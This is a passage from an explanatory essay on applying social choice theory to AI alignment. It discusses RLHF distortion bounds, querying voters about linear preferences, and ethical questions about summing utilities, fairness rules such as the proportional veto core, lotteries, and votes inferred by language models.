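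The results do not contradict one another. Gölz and colleagues built their exponential example on a mismatch, and explicitly left open what happens without one. Oko and colleagues also analyse a version of RLHF that clips the rewards, limiting how extreme they can be, whereas the example from Gölz and colleagues has no such limit. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* includes no penalty for moving away from the original model, so its bounds on Borda apply only when training can change the model by any amount.

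The practical advice is to collect comparisons between responses from the model the developer is about to train. Reusing an old data set, or one with responses from other models, gives less assurance that reward training will serve people well on average. The two papers' theorems conflict less than their titles suggest, because Nash learning's proven advantage shrinks to a constant factor when the data are well matched.

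### Finding the average voter from single answers

Besides using noise, a developer can learn about strength of preference by asking different people about different pairs, if options have vectors. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, each voter has a vector v of length 1, whose entries may be negative. When a voter compares two options, the answer depends only on the direction q from one option's vector to the other's, and the voter says yes to q if v · q is at least zero.

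Suppose the developer asks about directions drawn uniformly at random. A voter at (1, 0) accepts every direction in the right half of the circle and rejects every direction in the left half. If we count each rejected direction as (0, 0), the average is (0.318, 0), the voter's vector divided by π. The same holds for every voter in two dimensions, and in d dimensions only the constant changes. Because the constant is the same for every voter, the developer can estimate the average voter vector by asking each person one question, averaging over everyone in the same way, and multiplying by the constant.

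As in the instance-optimal algorithm, the developer can find the option with the highest welfare by knowing only this average vector about the voters. Ge and colleagues' method requires on the order of d/ε² voters to estimate it to within an error ε. With 768 dimensions and an error of 0.1, d/ε² is about 77,000, before a constant and a factor that depends on how certain the developer wants to be. A large developer could afford to survey that many people.

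Halpern and colleagues explain that vote shares on a fixed pair of options cannot reliably identify the option with higher welfare unless the chance of choosing an option is linear in the utility difference. The method avoids this problem by making two strong assumptions: that the developer can generate a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction, and that every voter's vector has the same length. The second assumption treats all voters as having equally strong feelings overall, which the method cannot measure because voters' answers do not reveal the length of their vectors.

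Under the same assumptions, ordinary reward training also finds the welfare-best option. At the best Bradley-Terry fit, the average of the directions weighted by their predicted chance of a yes equals the average of the directions that people accepted. If the question vectors have equal length and cover all directions evenly, the predicted average points along the reward vector θ by symmetry, and the actual average points along the average voter vector. θ therefore points the same way as the average voter and ranks the options by their welfare. This requirement on the questions is close to the condition under which Hollender and Kraiczy proved that training respects unanimous preferences, and it is just as hard to meet with responses that a language model happens to produce.

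### Why a second answer helps

The average vector does not show how much voters differ. Suppose half the voters in one two-dimensional population are at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), while in another, half are at (0, 1) and half at (0, −1). The average vector is (0, 0) in both, and every question splits both populations evenly (apart from ties). But an option at (1, 0) has utility 1 for half the first population and −1 for the other half, while everyone in the second population values it at 0.

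Asking each person two questions is enough to tell the two populations apart. If the questions use the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), each person in the first population answers both the same way, while each person in the second answers yes to one and no to the other. The developer needs to know which two answers came from the same person, so the populations can't be distinguished from a data set that omits this link, even if everyone answered many questions.

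The average vector is the first *moment* of the distribution of voters. The second moment averages the products of pairs of entries and determines how much utilities vary. Higher moments average products of three or more entries, and all the moments together determine the whole distribution. Ge and colleagues prove the following:

| Answers from each person | What they determine |
|---|---|
| One comparison | The average vector and the other odd moments, but not the second moment |
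| Two comparisons | The whole distribution |
| k comparisons | The first k moments, with far fewer people than the method for two comparisons needs |
| One graded comparison | The whole distribution, for almost every threshold |

Two comparisons are enough because any product of an even number of entries splits into two odd products. One comparison per person determines the averages of odd products, and each person's pair of answers shows how two odd products vary together. Graded comparisons, which ask whether people prefer one option by more than a set amount, also separate the two populations. Half of the first population would say they strongly favour the direction (1, 0), and none of the second would.

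The distribution is much easier to determine in principle than to estimate. For the fourth moment in ten dimensions, the bound on the number of people needed is about 2 billion times larger with two comparisons per person than with four. Both bounds may be loose, and Ge and colleagues give no bound for graded comparisons. Estimating the second moment takes far fewer people. With two comparisons per person, the number needed is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions, d. A developer could use the second moment to choose an option with high average utility and a small spread between people, by maximizing the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

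Halpern and colleagues describe other sources of such information. Under suitable conditions, asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal the distribution of preferences almost completely. The time someone takes to answer may also indicate how strong their preference is, and a developer can record it without asking more questions.

### Why a committee needs more than the average

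Sometimes a developer wants several options that together represent different people, such as a set of answers to show side by side. Ge and colleagues score such a set, called a committee, by how much each voter values their favourite option in it. Unlike the utility of a single option, this value is not a linear function of the voter's vector, so the voters' average vector is not enough to calculate the committee's score.

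Suppose the developer must choose two of the options (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for one of the two populations above. In the first population, choosing (1, 0) and (−1, 0) gives every voter a favourite worth 1, while choosing (0, 1) and (0, −1) gives everyone 0. In the second population, these values are swapped. Each option on its own has zero welfare in both populations, so a developer who knew only the average vector would have no reason to prefer either pair.

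Here the second moment is enough to find the right pair, but the general guarantee needs many more moments. To come within ε of the best committee when no utility exceeds 1, Ge and colleagues use the first 2d/ε moments, where d is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions and an error of 0.1, that is 200 moments, far more than anyone could estimate from a realistic number of people.

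## Ethical assumptions in the welfare measure

Every method described so far counts as better if it leads to a higher sum of utilities, and this standard is part of the definition of distortion. But whether an AI system should choose the option with the highest sum is an ethical question, and people who accept all the theorems can still disagree about it.

### Harsanyi's case for the sum

By the 1950s many economists had stopped adding up utilities because critics had argued that nobody could measure or compare them. John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, revived the practice with an argument about risk.

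His theorem makes three assumptions. Each person has preferences over lotteries as well as over options, and these are consistent enough for the person to be maximising expected utility. Anyone who judges what is best for society is consistent in the same way. And if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the social judgement is indifferent too. It follows that the value of option x to society, apart from a constant, is

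W(x) = λ₁u₁(x) + … + λ_n u_n(x)

where u_i(x) is person i's utility and λ_i is a fixed weight.

The third assumption means that W can depend only on the list of people's utilities. If a fair coin toss decides between x and y, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for x and y, and the social value of the toss is halfway between W(x) and W(y). Other probabilities give the corresponding weighted averages, so W must be a linear function of people's utilities.

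The theorem does not show that everyone should count equally. As *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes, it leaves the weights open.

The meaning of the utility numbers is also open. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that these utilities may have no connection to well-being. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), Harsanyi reports a similar complaint from Kenneth Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls, who held that such utilities only express attitudes to gambling. Harsanyi replies that gambles make differences in utility observable, because a person gains more by moving from A to A′ than from B to B′ exactly when they prefer an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A.

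This reply relies on observed choices between gambles, which alignment data lack because annotators only rank responses. An inner product could match every ranking an annotator gives and still misrepresent their utilities in Harsanyi's sense. His theorem is a good argument for adding up utilities if we have the right ones, but we can't determine from rankings whether we do.

### Comparing one person with another

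Adding utilities also requires a common unit. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), Lionel Robbins recalled a story about a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the claim but thought that no scientific demonstration could refute it. For him, treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was an ethical assumption. An article in Mises Wire, an outlet for the Austrian school of economics, points out that Robbins did not consider comparisons between people meaningless, though readers often attribute that stronger view to him. Arrow did consider them meaningless in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), so he built the theorem in that book on rankings alone.

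Harsanyi thought that economists and philosophers influenced by logical positivism, a movement that dismissed unverifiable claims as meaningless, had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's utilities. If you have a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, you can ask which of your friends would enjoy it most, and your answer may be wrong without being meaningless. He imagined a function V(A, R) that gives the utility of any position A to a person with psychological characteristics R. We know V only roughly, and our guesses are worst for people whose culture differs from ours. He admitted that the comparison might be impossible for something like a taste for esoteric abstract art.

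That exception matters more for AI systems than for his examples, which were the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life. He expected few public decisions to depend on the hard cases, but a developer deciding how a model should discuss religion or abortion with users in many countries faces them all the time.

### Giving every voter the same total

Studies of distortion set the unit by normalising, usually so that each voter's utilities or vector entries sum to 1. The next table shows the effect this can have when only one voter needs rescaling.

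| | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Voter 3, before rescaling | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Welfare before rescaling | 1.4 | **1.5** | 1.1 | |
| Voter 3, after rescaling | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Welfare after rescaling | **1.2** | 1.0 | 0.8 | |

Halving voter 3's utilities changes the best option from b to a. This rescaling discards a fact about welfare if voter 3 cares twice as much as the others, but it corrects a distortion if voter 3 only uses bigger numbers. The rankings are the same in both cases, so deciding whether to rescale requires a view about how much influence each person should have.

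Someone who wants equal influence still has to define it. If we instead set each voter's best option to 1 and worst to 0, b wins again, with 2 points against 1.33 for c and 1 for a. Voter 2 gains most from this change because a fixed total makes voters who like several options divide their support.

In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Aziz (2019) collects the reasons for normalising utilities. Making everyone's utilities add up to the same total resembles giving everyone one vote, and it stops people from gaining influence by reporting huge utilities. It also makes reasonable welfare guarantees possible, a motive he calls "somewhat 'self-serving'".

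He adds a justification that doesn't require comparing utility between people. If a winner has at least 1/D of the highest normalised welfare, no other option can give every voter at least D times the utility they get from the winner and give some voter more than that, because its total would then be more than D times the winner's. Multiplying one voter's utilities by a constant multiplies both sides of that voter's comparison by the same constant, so the result holds whatever scale each voter's utilities are on.

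This observation is neat, but it preserves only a very weak guarantee. In the earlier example with 16 copies of e₁, plurality elected e₂ and gave 93 of 100 voters nothing. That outcome passes Aziz's test for every D above 1, because the other seven voters value all the options equally, so no option can give them more. The welfare guarantee is useful because it counts such an outcome as bad, which requires comparing the welfare of the 93 voters with that of the other seven.

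Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik cite Aziz and describe normalised voter vectors as giving all voters equal influence, but influence is still uneven in the linear model. With two options at (1, 0) and (0, 1), one voter at (1, 0), and four voters at (0.4, 0.6), the first option has a welfare of 2.6 and the second 2.4. One person who cares about a single feature therefore outweighs four who care about both. Each voter's entries sum to 1 in this example. If the voter vectors are scaled to length 1 instead, the second option wins by 3.33 to 3.22. A developer who picks the scaling for mathematical convenience is also deciding whether people who care about a single feature should get extra weight.

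### Harm, and values that no option expresses

As Harsanyi explains, utilitarians do not need a common zero point for everyone's utilities, because adding a constant to one person's utilities changes every option's total by the same amount. Measuring distortion does require one, because distortion is a ratio of totals, and adding the same constant to both totals can change their ratio.

Suppose a response contains a joke that 90 people value at 1 and 10 people find hurtful and value at −8. Its total welfare is 10, while a plain answer worth 0.2 to everyone has a total of 20. Adding 8 to every utility removes the negative numbers and changes the totals to 810 and 820. The ratio of the plain answer's welfare to the joke's falls from 2 to about 1.01, so choosing the joke now looks almost perfect. Regret, the difference between the totals, is 10 in both versions.

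Normalising each person's values afterwards can erase the harm. Suppose two people both value the plain answer at 0.2, but one values the joke at −8 and the other, who finds it merely pointless, values it at 0. If we set each person's worst option to 0 and scale their total to 1, both end up with 0 for the joke and 1 for the plain answer. A developer who wants the difference to count could rule out seriously harmful responses before the vote, but would then need a fair way of deciding which responses qualify.

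The assumption that every voter's vector lies in the cone of the options also has an ethical side. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik explain it as requiring options rich enough to describe voters' preferences, so that nobody has zero utility for everything. If all of a model's responses about care for the dying treat it as a medical and legal matter, people who see it mainly as a religious duty may find nothing of value in any of them. The assumption excludes these people from the theory. If we drop it and still maximise the sum, they count for very little, like the 99 voters outside the cone whom a single voter outweighed in an earlier example.

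A better remedy is to write more options. Fish and colleagues generated statements from what participants had written, which gives unusual views a chance of appearing on the list. A developer could also ask people whether any option is acceptable to them, and treat many "no" answers as a reason to start again.

### Choosing by something other than the sum

Suppose 100 people are deciding whether a chatbot should joke about religion freely (a), only when the user invites it (b), or never (c).

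| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 60 people | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Each of 40 people | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Welfare | **40** | 36 | 24 |

The sum is higher for a than for b, because a gives 60 people 0.2 more each and the other 40 people 0.2 less each. Rawls objected to this kind of reasoning in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons by treating society as if it were one individual. One person may sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later because the same person gets both, but here the people who lose receive none of the gain.

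Several other goals lead to different choices. Write n for the number of people and |T| for the size of a group T:

| Goal | Condition | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Maximise the sum of u_i(x) | a |
| Egalitarian minimum | Maximise the smallest u_i(x) | b |
| Nash welfare | Maximise the product of all u_i(x) | b |
| Proportional fairness | Find a lottery p for which the average of u_i(x)/u_i(p) is at most 1 for every option x | a with probability 10%, b with 90% |
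| Proportional veto core | Allow x only if no group T unanimously prefers more than a share 1 − \|T\|/n of the options to it | b |

Apart from the lottery in the fourth row, the table considers only single options.

The egalitarian minimum reflects the separateness of persons but can be extreme. It would lower 99 people from 0.9 to 0.31 to raise one person from 0.30 to 0.31. Rawls applied his principle to how a society's basic institutions treat its worst-off members, so it does not obviously extend to choices such as how humorous a chatbot should be. In later work, he measured the position of the worst off by basic goods instead of utility.

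Nash welfare doesn't require comparing different people's utility scales. Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product for every option, so, as Aziz notes, the winner stays the same. But it does require a zero point, so the ethical decision becomes where to set zero instead of how large to make each person's unit. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) gives the version used in bargaining theory, which first subtracts what each person would get without an agreement. If the chatbot avoids all jokes until people agree, either a or b would leave 40 people worse off, so bargaining stays at c.

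Proportional fairness divides what each person would get from a rival option by what they get now, so the units cancel. The lottery in the table gives the larger group 0.42 each and the smaller group 0.28. Against a, the average ratio is 0.6 × 0.6/0.42 + 0.4 × 0.1/0.28 = 1, which just meets the condition. Choosing a for certain would give an average ratio of 2.4 against c. Ebadian and colleagues proved that a rule using only rankings can keep the largest such average to order log m, where m is the number of options, without any assumption about people's scales. This bound grows more slowly than the order √m that their other rule guarantees for normalised welfare.

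The proportional veto core also works with rankings alone. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for choosing statements that a divided group can share. In effect, each of the 100 voters crosses out one percent of the list, starting with what they like least. Option a makes up a third of the list, so 40 opponents are enough to remove it, but 30 would not be.

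Chooi and colleagues criticize the Schulze rule, the voting rule inside the Habermas Machine, which always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one. In this example the Condorcet winner is a, which beats each rival by 60 votes to 40. They imagine a language model that writes 99 neutral summaries and one insult to a minority. If voters see the neutral summaries as interchangeable, a slight majority can elect the insult under Schulze. Under the veto core, a small minority can block the insult because it is such a small part of the model's output.

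This protection depends on how often each kind of statement appears in the list. If the list contains two wordings of a, they make up half of it, and the 40 opponents can no longer remove both. The 60 supporters can now exclude b, so one of the wordings of a replaces it. Chooi and colleagues accept this dependence and recommend drawing statements from a source that voters find broadly acceptable. The developer's choice of source then matters as much as the choice of embedding did for the instance-optimal rule.

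In the experiments, the Schulze and plurality voting rules sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the veto core. Statements that a language model wrote to find common ground usually came close to it, unless the model was poorly matched to the population. But ChatGPT also simulated the voters, so the results are weak evidence of how satisfied real minorities would be.

For an AI system that has to serve everyone, the veto core is an attractive check on any rule that maximises the sum. It doesn't depend on measuring how strongly people feel, and it gives a large minority definite protection. It is less convincing as a complete rule, because it can leave several options and gives no way to choose between them.

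### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

All of these goals start from what people prefer, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues is a mistake. People form preferences from values and reasons, often on the spot, and may regard some values as impossible to trade off against each other. A single number for each option loses that structure, so the combined numbers may reflect neither welfare nor what people could justify to one another.

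They also point out that developers may confuse an annotator's judgment by one standard, such as which response is less harmful, with the annotator's overall preference. They propose many systems, each aligned with standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people affected, such as the standards of a good assistant, instead of one system aligned with humanity's combined preferences. They present this as a research agenda and do not claim to have a decisive argument.

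Pigou (1951) observed in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* that the satisfaction people get from something is not always proportional to how strongly they wanted it, partly because they make mistakes. Similarly, annotators comparing responses might choose one that flatters them but serves them badly.

One reply is to ask people for their moral preferences instead of their personal ones. Harsanyi distinguished the two, describing moral preferences as those people form by trying to give everyone's interests equal weight, and thought that only these should guide judgements about social welfare. Heath (1988) considers judgements based entirely on moral preferences highly improbable in real life, but a developer does not need perfect impartiality. Asking "Which response should an assistant give to people who disagree about this?" would probably produce more useful answers than asking "Which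 do you like better?"

A more basic reply is that people will also disagree about the standards. If the negotiators fail to agree, there must be a procedure for deciding what happens next. Requiring unanimity favours whatever rule is already in place. Voting on written standards brings back all the familiar problems, including clones, cyclic majorities and the scale of utilities. The objection is a strong reason not to treat quick comparisons of responses as a measure of human values. It is a much weaker reason to abandon social choice, since people can vote on the standards themselves and give their reasons before ranking them.

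### Drawing values by lot

Rejecting lotteries would worsen the distortion guarantee. With d dimensions, the linear stable lottery rule guarantees a distortion of order √d, while no deterministic rule can guarantee better than order d².

The sum also leaves out a possible reason to use lotteries. Suppose two people want opposite responses equally strongly. The expected sum is the same whether we choose one person's response outright or toss a coin, but the coin seems fairer because it gives both a chance. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967, and Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces Amartya Sen's later criticism back to him.

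The outcome depends greatly on whether the developer runs the lottery once or for every conversation. In the earlier example, free joking has a ten percent chance. A single draw would probably spare the 40 objectors completely, but it might expose them to the jokes for as long as the system runs. A fresh draw for every conversation would allow free joking in about 100,000 of every million conversations. Expected utility is the same under both methods, but only the second guarantees each side close to its share.

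With a fresh draw, nobody can tell what standards the system will follow next time. Revel and Pénigaud argue that an agent is accountable only if others know what to expect from it. They use this to criticise language models as political decision-makers, but it applies equally to a chatbot that changes its principles at random.

A lottery seems acceptable where everyone could live with each outcome, such as a choice of tone or examples. It is hard to justify to people who see one of the outcomes as a serious wrong, since an insult is just as offensive when it is rare. A developer could first remove every option outside the proportional veto core and draw from the rest, but the distortion guarantee would then cover only the remaining options.

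### Votes that nobody cast

An embedding can also supply votes that people never cast. This is appealing when there are too many responses for anyone to rank, and when people who abstain would otherwise have no say. *Generative AI voting* (2026) studies language models that represent absent voters and concludes that fair methods of collective choice are resilient to the models' biases and inconsistencies.

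Revel and Pénigaud argue that such results should never bind anyone. In an ordinary election, people decide for themselves how to turn their views into a vote, and everyone can see that each person has one. With inferred votes, a system assigns the numbers in a way voters cannot follow, so they cannot give informed consent to the method or check that it treats them equally. A language model also bears no responsibility for its output, so people have nobody to hold to account. If citizens defer to it because it seems wiser than they are, they give up the authority to overrule it.

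Better accuracy would answer only some of this. Blair and colleagues found that even their best method for natural votes mispredicted more than a fifth of the comparisons. Even if a model predicted every vote correctly, the people concerned would not have authorised anything, just as a perfect opinion poll does not elect a government. Revel and Pénigaud add that there is no pre-existing collective will to discover, because the outcome depends on which options people see and how the votes are combined. A prediction can therefore match individual answers without being the one correct account of what the group wants.

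Some of their objections are weaker against linear social choice than against a language model that writes a verdict directly, because anyone with the rankings, the vectors and the code can rerun a linear program and check the result. The embedding is still opaque, which is a problem even when every ranking comes from a real person. The same 100 rankings elected three different options when only the vectors changed, so the result depended on someone other than the voters deciding how much each ranking revealed about their utilities.

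Revel and Pénigaud compare a good summary of public opinion to a compass, which helps a group find its way without fixing the route. On that view, a developer could use inferred votes to narrow thousands of responses to a short list, publish the list, and have people vote on it directly. Participants should also be able to see and correct the preferences the system infers for them. A private company could do this for its own model, but for decisions with public authority, Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions still lack the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.
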